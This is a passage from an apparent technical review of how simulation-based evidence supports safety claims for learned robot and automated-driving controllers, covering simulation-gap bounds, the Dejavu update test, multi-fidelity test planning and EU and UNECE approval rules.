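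They then adjusted each controller until it passed hundreds of simulated runs with random obstacles, and tried it on hardware without further tuning. The wheeled robots succeeded in 40 of 40 runs and the four-legged robot in 10 of 10. By the same formula, these results are compatible with failure rates of up to 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged robot.

The gap bound applies to one step, and a run could last 200 steps. If the steps were independent, the wheeled robot would have a 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of staying within its bound for the whole run, and the four-legged robot would have a 0.2% chance.

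The disturbances in the simulated runs are also milder than the bound allows, because the program draws them at random and they partly cancel. Over 100 steps, independent random errors of up to 1 cm typically add up to about 6 cm, but if a weak motor causes a 1 cm error in the same direction every time, the errors add up to 1 m. Drawing the disturbances at random matters here because the wheeled robot can drive only 0.7 cm in a step, so no controller would pass if they could always push it 19.8 cm in the worst direction.

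Trying several controllers weakens the result further. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot. If ten unsafe controllers each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

### Gap functions

A single bound of 5.08 m for all speeds up to 10 m/s is too strict for slower cars, like the fixed pass mark discussed earlier. At 5 m/s with a pedestrian 4 m ahead, the car's coarse margin is only 2.44 m, so it can't be certified with this bound. It can be certified with the speed-dependent gap, 0.3v + v²/48, which is 2.02 m at 5 m/s.

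Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, construct such a function for any state x and control input u. Their reference is a detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality. They cover the range of states with a grid so fine that no state is further than r from a grid point. For every grid point and every allowed input, they run one step in the simple model and one in the simulator. They then fit a formula that lies above all the measured differences but is otherwise as low as possible. The difference could be larger between grid points, so they add an allowance:

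|next state in the simulator − next state in the model| ≤ formula(x, u) + L·r.

L limits how quickly the difference and the formula can change from one state to another. If L is correct and the simulator is deterministic, the bound holds for every state and input in the range, not just for 95% of trials. But the program estimates L from the data. If no grid point fell between 14 and 15 m, where the perception network in the earlier example misses pedestrians, the estimate of L would be far too small, and the bound would be wrong at the distances where the controller fails.

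A finer grid makes the bound tighter. In a test with a pendulum, reducing r to a fifth of its value lowered the largest bound on the error in the pendulum's speed from 0.203 to 0.056. The same reduction takes about 25 times as many grid points for two variables, and 15,625 times as many for six.

Later versions relax some of the assumptions. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaces the formula with a neural network, so the user doesn't have to guess its form, and allows any input within a range. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) allows for random variation in the simulator. All three versions use simulators as the reference, PyBullet for the pendulum and Gazebo for wheeled robots.

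| Version | What the bound covers | Time to construct it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula (2024) | Every state in the range and a finite list of inputs | Pendulum 1.9 hours, wheeled robot 7.3 hours |
| Neural network (2025) | Every state and input in the range | Wheeled robot about 1.5 days |
| Random simulator (2026) | The average next state, with a stated probability of 93.8% for the pendulum and 95.95% for the wheeled robot | Pendulum 0.4 hours, wheeled robot 8.7 hours |

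In the first two studies, a controller designed for the simple model alone failed in the detailed simulator. The wheeled robot hit an obstacle, and the pendulum left its permitted range. Controllers designed for the model plus the gap function succeeded, though the pendulum could only start from a smaller set of states.

For the neural version, most of the bound came from the allowance for states between samples. In the direction with the larger bound, the network's values at the sampled points were at most 0.11 m, and the allowance added about 0.20 m.

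The third study uses a nondeterministic simulator, Gazebo with random variation. In 1,000 runs from the same starting position, the wheeled robot's 2024 controller collided 44 times. To construct the new bound, the study repeated every sampled step 1,000 times and compared the average result with the model's prediction. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

That result is stronger than the guarantee, which concerns only the average path. If 90% of runs pass an obstacle at a distance of 1 m and 10% hit it, the average path still clears it by 0.9 m. The stated probabilities are also a problem, because the proof establishes them for each combination of state and input separately, then applies them as if they held for all combinations at once.

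The published bounds are also surprisingly large. In the 2024 test, the wheeled robot can drive at most 1 cm per step, but the bound allows an error of about 6 cm in each direction. In the 2026 test, the bound allows 11 cm. No controller can guarantee that the robot will avoid an obstacle if errors can push it several times faster than it can drive. The controller design may have used a longer time step or smaller errors, but the papers omit those details to save space. The successful runs show that accounting for the gap helps, but they don't confirm a worst-case guarantee.

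None of the controllers in these studies had to interpret camera images. For a controller that does, a bound on the vehicle's motion isn't enough, because the controller may respond differently to a real image than to a simulated one. A tester would also have to bound the difference between those responses, and the network's output can jump after a small change in the image.

### After the controller, environment or scenarios change

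The robot's gap of 0.105 came from whole runs with one walking controller, so a new controller would need a new measurement. Gap functions compare single steps without any controller, so they also cover a new controller as long as its states and inputs stay within the range.

A bound from random trials depends on how the tester chose them. Suppose a tester measures the braking gap in 59 trials, at speeds drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 10 m/s, and uses the largest gap as the bound. The fastest trial will typically be at about 9.8 m/s, which gives a bound of 4.96 m. A new trial chosen in the same way exceeds this bound about 2% of the time. But if an updated controller always approaches pedestrians at 10 m/s, the gap is 5.08 m, which exceeds the bound every time, even though the car and the simulators haven't changed.

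A tester can allow for a limited change in how often each kind of scenario occurs. If no kind becomes more than r times as common as it was in the trials, the probability of exceeding the bound grows by at most a factor of r. A 5% probability could become 10% if some scenarios become twice as common. At a factor of 20 it could reach 100%, so the guarantee is lost.

The gap changes with the environment. Akella and colleagues repeated their walking test on grass, on sand and on a ramp with a slope of about 4 degrees. The gap rose from 0.105 in the laboratory to 0.127 on the ramp, so a simulated margin of 0.12 would have been enough in the laboratory but not on the ramp. Conditions can also change within the laboratory, where the failure probably happened because the motors weakened as the battery lost charge.

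Task success may not reveal such a change. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a robot can still place objects accurately on new hardware while exceeding its force limits.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, handle frequent controller updates with a safety guarantee that doesn't depend on the simulator. Their method, Dejavu, trains each new controller in simulation, tests it on recordings of the current safe controller running the real system, and lets it control that system only after it passes.

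The test reweights the recordings, as in importance sampling. If the old controller chose hard braking 50% of the time in some situation and the new one would choose it 60% of the time, that step gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. The weights multiply over a run, so ten such steps give a weight of 6.2 and 100 give about 83 million, which would make the estimate useless. Training can therefore include a penalty that keeps the new controller close to the old one. The old controller must also choose its actions partly at random, because the recordings contain no data on the effects of actions it never takes.

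Each step has a penalty, such as 1 for entering a hazardous area. Dejavu computes an upper limit on the new controller's average total penalty, using a betting method like SureSim's, and approves the controller if that limit is below a set threshold. An inaccurate simulator tends to produce controllers that need more real data to pass or that never pass, but it doesn't make the test less reliable.

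Dejavu divides the allowed risk among the tests to cover an unlimited number of updates. This prevents someone from getting around the guarantee by trying controllers until one happens to pass. In the simplest scheme, the first test gets 1/2 of the total risk, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on, so the shares never add up to more than 1. Dejavu improves on this scheme by passing the share of each successful test on to later ones.

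Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three standard learning problems, with a second simulation standing in for the real system. They deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. Over 20 repetitions of each problem, Dejavu met its safety guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A method that learned directly in the "real" system earned the most but often broke the cost limit. On two of the problems, Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps of real data, which would take over 11 days of continuous operation to collect at ten steps per second.

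"Safe" here means that the average cost stays below the limit. Individual runs can still exceed it, as with the averages estimated from paired runs. The guarantee also assumes that the real system and its starting conditions don't change, so a controller that passes on recordings from dry roads has no guarantee on ice.

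## Planning tests across levels and judging whether the evidence suffices

Most of the methods above combine two simulators, or a simulator and a robot. A carmaker has more platforms, from a model on a desktop computer to the finished car in traffic. It has to divide its budget among them, and then an approval authority has to decide whether the results are good enough.

### From a model on a computer to a car in traffic

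Engineers name most test levels after the part of the real system they connect to a simulation, or put "in the loop". EU Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, defines the levels up to the test track. The last column of the table gives examples of failures that usually can't appear at earlier levels.

| Level | What is real | What is simulated | Failures that first become visible |
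|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | The control logic, the car and its surroundings | Wrong logic, such as never braking for stationary objects |
| Software-in-the-loop | Nearly final software on an ordinary computer | The car, its electronics and its surroundings | Programming errors, or two programs that use different units |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The final hardware of one subsystem, running the final software | The rest of the car and its surroundings | Slow computation, faulty connections |
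| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car, on a test bed or track | Some or all of the surroundings | Weak brakes, delayed steering |
| Closed course | The car, the road and the sensor readings | Nothing, though dummies stand in for people | Objects that the real sensors miss |
| Operation | Everything | Nothing | Situations that nobody thought of staging |

A neural network itself may change at the hardware level, because engineers often store its weights with fewer digits so it runs fast enough on the car's chip.

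In the braking example, suppose 0.1 seconds of the 0.3-second delay comes from the car's computer and 0.2 seconds from pressure building up in the brakes. For the pedestrian 9 m ahead of a car at 10 m/s, a software test with the coarse simulator gives a margin of +2.75 m. Connecting the real computer reduces the margin to +1.75 m, which is still a pass. If the rig also includes the real brake hydraulics, the margin falls to −0.25 m, and the engineers discover the collision before anyone drives the car. Otherwise, they discover it when they test the whole car, where weaker braking reduces the margin to −2.33 m.

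Both rigs would count as hardware-in-the-loop. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these labels don't specify which components are real. They instead describe each test by six components: the road and weather, other road users, the sensor readings, the car's estimate of its own position, the steering and brakes, and the computer with its driving software. If a test report lists all six, readers can work out which failures the test could have found.

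Higher-fidelity levels allow fewer tests. Hardware runs in real time, so one rig can run at most 4,320 scenarios of 20 seconds in a day, while software tests can run on hundreds of computers at once. Testers therefore usually cover many scenarios in software and repeat a small selection on hardware.

Learned controllers make the sequence harder to follow. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, point out that testers of conventional systems can move up through the levels without necessarily returning to an earlier phase. A learned system's behaviour changes when its training data change, so a retrained network may have to be tested again from the lowest level.

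### Choosing the next test under a budget

Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI systems, according to slides from the defence information centre CSIAC (2025) on a US defence test guidebook. Testers therefore need a rule for deciding which tests to leave out.

A group at Purdue University has developed one for the US Department of Defense. Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, start from a list of requirements and the failure modes that go with them. For each requirement, the tester keeps a probability P that the system meets it in the real operating environment, and measures the remaining uncertainty as entropy:

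H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

The tester also lists the available models, from crude to detailed. The cost of testing with each one is the product of three factors, so doubling all three makes a test eight times as expensive. The procedure then repeats four steps:

1. An acquisition rule, like those in Bayesian optimisation, picks a model that promises to reduce the uncertainty at low cost.
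2. The tester runs the system in that model.
3. Bayes' rule updates P for the requirement.
4. Testing stops once the entropy is below 0.01 bits.

The stopping rule is strict because an entropy of 0.01 bits corresponds to a P of about 99.9% or about 0.1%. In the second case, testing ends because the system almost certainly fails.

For example, suppose the probability P that a system meets one requirement starts at 50%. A system that meets the requirement passes every test, while one that doesn't passes half of the coarse tests and a tenth of the detailed ones. A detailed test takes ten times as much computation as a coarse one. Each coarse pass doubles the odds that the system meets the requirement, so after 11 passes the odds are 2,048 to 1, which is enough to stop. Reaching the stopping point with detailed tests alone takes four passes, which use as much computation as 40 coarse tests.

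This calculation treats the 11 coarse tests as independent, which they won't be if the simulator leaves out the cause of the failure. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a faulty system has a fault the coarse simulator can't show. Eleven passes then give odds of only 20 to 1, or about 95%, and more passes would not improve on that. Coarse tests alone therefore can't reach the stopping point. The cheapest plan that can is now five coarse tests and two detailed ones, at a cost of 25, which is 38% less than using the detailed simulator alone.

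The answer therefore depends on what probability the tester assigns to a fault that can't be detected at a given level. Paired runs provide some evidence about this probability. A tester who sets it to zero can reach 99.9% certainty using only the lowest-fidelity simulator.

### The roundabout case

Seif, Yang and colleagues tried the method on YOLOv8, a neural network that finds objects in video, using simulated footage of a car driving through a roundabout. They made the footage with the Unity game engine and then blocked out parts of the image. The requirements included working in rain, in direct overhead sunlight, with a random 25% of the view blocked and at 30 images per second. The network's average confidence in its vehicle detections also had to exceed 80%.

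The method reached the stopping point at 41% lower cost and used a wider range of models. The whole case took place in simulation, so it shows that the method can reduce the cost of reaching a chosen level of certainty, but it doesn't show whether a real car would have met the requirements.

Much also depends on how the requirements are worded. A network can be 90% confident that a shadow is a car, so average confidence is weak evidence of accuracy. The speed of 30 images per second depends on the computer, so only a test with the car's own hardware can settle it. None of the requirements concerns a collision, and the network didn't drive, so missing a car had no consequences within the test. Unless the tester adds weights, entropy treats all requirements alike, so a remaining 0.1% doubt about the video format counts as much as a 0.1% doubt about seeing a vehicle in the rain.

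Defence projects also split testing between organisations. The contractor tests during development, and government testers take over later, often without access to the contractor's data. In their earlier paper, Seif and colleagues propose treating all the results as one "body of evidence", and recommend that developers share summaries, document the fidelity of each model and work out how the models' results relate. Their example is a network that finds people and vehicles in drone video. They varied fidelity by blurring the video and using two drones with different cameras. A map of the network's errors showed that most were near the edges of the picture. A contractor could hand over such a map without revealing its training data, and the government could then place more test targets near the edges.

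### Judging a simulator for a stated use

The EU regulation calls for an assessment that establishes the simulator's "envelope", the range of uses for which it may support an approval. The assessment covers five factors: how the manufacturer manages its simulation software, the team's expertise, the description of the simulator and its limits, the origin of the data, and a technical part consisting of verification, validation and uncertainty analysis.

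Verification checks that a simulator solves its own equations correctly. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the coarse braking simulator stopped the car in 6.76 m, although its equations give 6.25 m. Shorter steps correct that error. Validation checks that the equations describe the real car. The reference stopping distance is 11.33 m, and shorter steps don't bring the coarse simulator closer to it.

Sensitivity analysis identifies the parameters that matter most. In the detailed simulator at 10 m/s, another 0.1 seconds of delay adds 1 m to the stopping distance and a 10% loss of braking adds 0.93 m. At 20 m/s, the same delay adds 2 m and the same braking loss adds 3.7 m. An engineer who wants to use the simulator on faster roads should therefore measure the brakes first.

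The manufacturer then works out how uncertain the results are. Suppose measurements give a delay of 0.3 ± 0.05 seconds and a braking rate of 6 ± 0.3 m/s². At 10 m/s, these uncertainties contribute about 0.5 m and 0.42 m to the uncertainty of the stopping distance, or 0.65 m together if the errors are independent. A safety margin of two standard deviations would be 1.3 m. The regulation requires "proper safety margins" that depend on this uncertainty. It also calls for manufacturers to separate irreducible random variation from lack of knowledge, which more measurements can reduce.

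If the simulator uses random numbers, the manufacturer must report the variance of the results and be able to repeat any run exactly. The manufacturer must also store every simulator version that produced data for the approval and collect the evidence in a "simulation handbook".

The regulation sets no numerical threshold for how closely simulated and real results must agree. The manufacturer defines the threshold and must justify it for the test's objective. This is sensible, because an error matters only if it can change the verdict. But the listed examples of measurements to compare, such as detection rates, speeds and the moment braking starts, don't include the verdict itself.

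One provision requires the validation scenarios to be "sufficient" for the simulator to perform in the same manner in scenarios outside them. This is plausible for brakes, but a manufacturer cannot show it for a learned controller. If a perception network misses pedestrians only between 14 and 15 m, validation at 10 and 20 m would not reveal the failure, and no finite list of scenarios can rule out a similar gap elsewhere.

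NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, similarly has engineers rate a simulation from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including verification, validation and the origin of its input data. Because the ratings are separate, reviewers are less likely to let good paperwork distract them from the fact that nobody has compared the model with reality.

### The official rules in late 2026

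The EU regulation, which is in force, still has the same credibility assessment after the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026. Until then, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. The amendment lifted that limit for automated valet parking, where cars move at very low speed, and added technical requirements for that use.

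The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which runs the main international forum for vehicle rules, first published guidelines that combine virtual, track and in-traffic tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after the vehicles are on the road. A July 2024 proposal, summarised in *ADS* (2024) on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, turned the advice on virtual testing into draft provisions.

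In June 2026 the forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The same rules exist under two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China aren't members of that treaty and voted on the rules under the other one.

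UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 Agreement, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the draft UNECE rules on automated driving rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers must also show that their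 simulators, track tests and road tests are credible. One of the last changes before the vote, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools.

This flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement, and the text still has gaps. In documents from October 2026 collected by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom lists requirements with no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. Japan proposes looking separately at end-to-end systems, in which a single network does the whole driving task, because such a network's decisions are hard to explain and its behaviour is hard to reproduce. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

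### One programme and the claims it supports

A safety case is weak if its tests don't match its claims. Fremont and colleagues published results from both simulation and track tests, which makes their work a useful example. They tested Apollo, a driving program that uses neural networks for perception. The project covered only a right turn with a hesitating pedestrian, so it isn't a full safety case.

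| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| 1,294 simulated variations, about 2% unsafe | Failures are concentrated in certain variations of this situation | The car fails in 2% of such turns in traffic |
| 8 track runs of simulated failures, 5 unsafe | The real car can fail in this situation | The simulator finds most real failures |
| 15 track runs of simulated passes, 1 unsafe | The simulator misses some failures | Simulated passes are usually safe to rely on |
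| 4 track runs simulated again | The simulated path differs from the real one by about a metre | The simulator is equally accurate in other situations |

The claim in the second row needs the least evidence, a single collision on the track. An approval would depend on the third claim, which has the weakest support. To claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of simulated passes fail on the track, the team would need 59 randomly chosen track runs without a failure, or 93 runs with one failure. At about two and a half person-hours per run, this would take about 150 to 230 person-hours for one situation at one junction.

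Neither level supports a claim about how often the car would injure someone on public roads. Such a claim would also require data on how often pedestrians hesitate in front of turning cars, and the same testing and data for every other situation the car might meet. Tests in traffic can measure how often these situations occur, but they produce few failures.

### When the developer chooses both the simulator and the scenarios

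Evidence of this kind is open to the obvious objection that it comes from the company seeking approval. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer builds or buys the simulator, picks the scenarios for validating it, sets the thresholds and writes the handbook. The approval authority cannot replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with its own.

Even an honest developer can overstate a controller's reliability by retraining it on the scenarios used to test it. Suppose a controller fails in 10% of all situations, and its developer tests it in 100 scenarios. The developer finds about ten failures, retrains the network until they disappear, and reports no failures. If the retraining helped mainly with those ten scenarios, the controller may still fail in 9% of new ones. Similarly, a simulator can seem more accurate than it is if engineers adjust it to match the same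 recordings they use to validate it.

One response is independent validation. In the EU, the authority assesses the manufacturer's documents and may carry out physical tests of the complete simulation tool. Under the draft UN regulation, the assessor selects scenarios for confirmatory tests. A European Commission note from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says the assessor may base the selection on the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case.

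That helps more with choosing scenarios than with choosing a simulator. The same note allows confirmatory tests to be virtual, as long as they stay within what the simulation tools can do. If an assessor runs new scenarios in the manufacturer's own simulator, and the simulator omits the brake delay, the assessor will miss the same collisions as the manufacturer. A second simulator from another supplier would be a better check, provided it doesn't leave out the same things.

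The stronger reply is to hold back some physical tests, which the assessor chooses after the developer has frozen the software and doesn't reveal beforehand. With 50 such tests, the controller that still fails in 9% of new situations has less than a 1% chance of passing them all. The assessor can also use the results to correct the simulated averages if the scenarios are drawn at random from those the car will meet and each one is run in the simulator too.

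Once the developer has seen the failures in the held-out tests and retrained the network on them, however, the next version needs new tests. Held-out tests are also far too few to find rare failures, because a controller that fails once in 100 situations has a 61% chance of passing all 50. To catch these failures, the EU regulation relies on reports from the road. Manufacturers must notify the authorities of safety-critical occurrences without delay, and show every year that the vehicles' performance is consistent with what they found before the sale.
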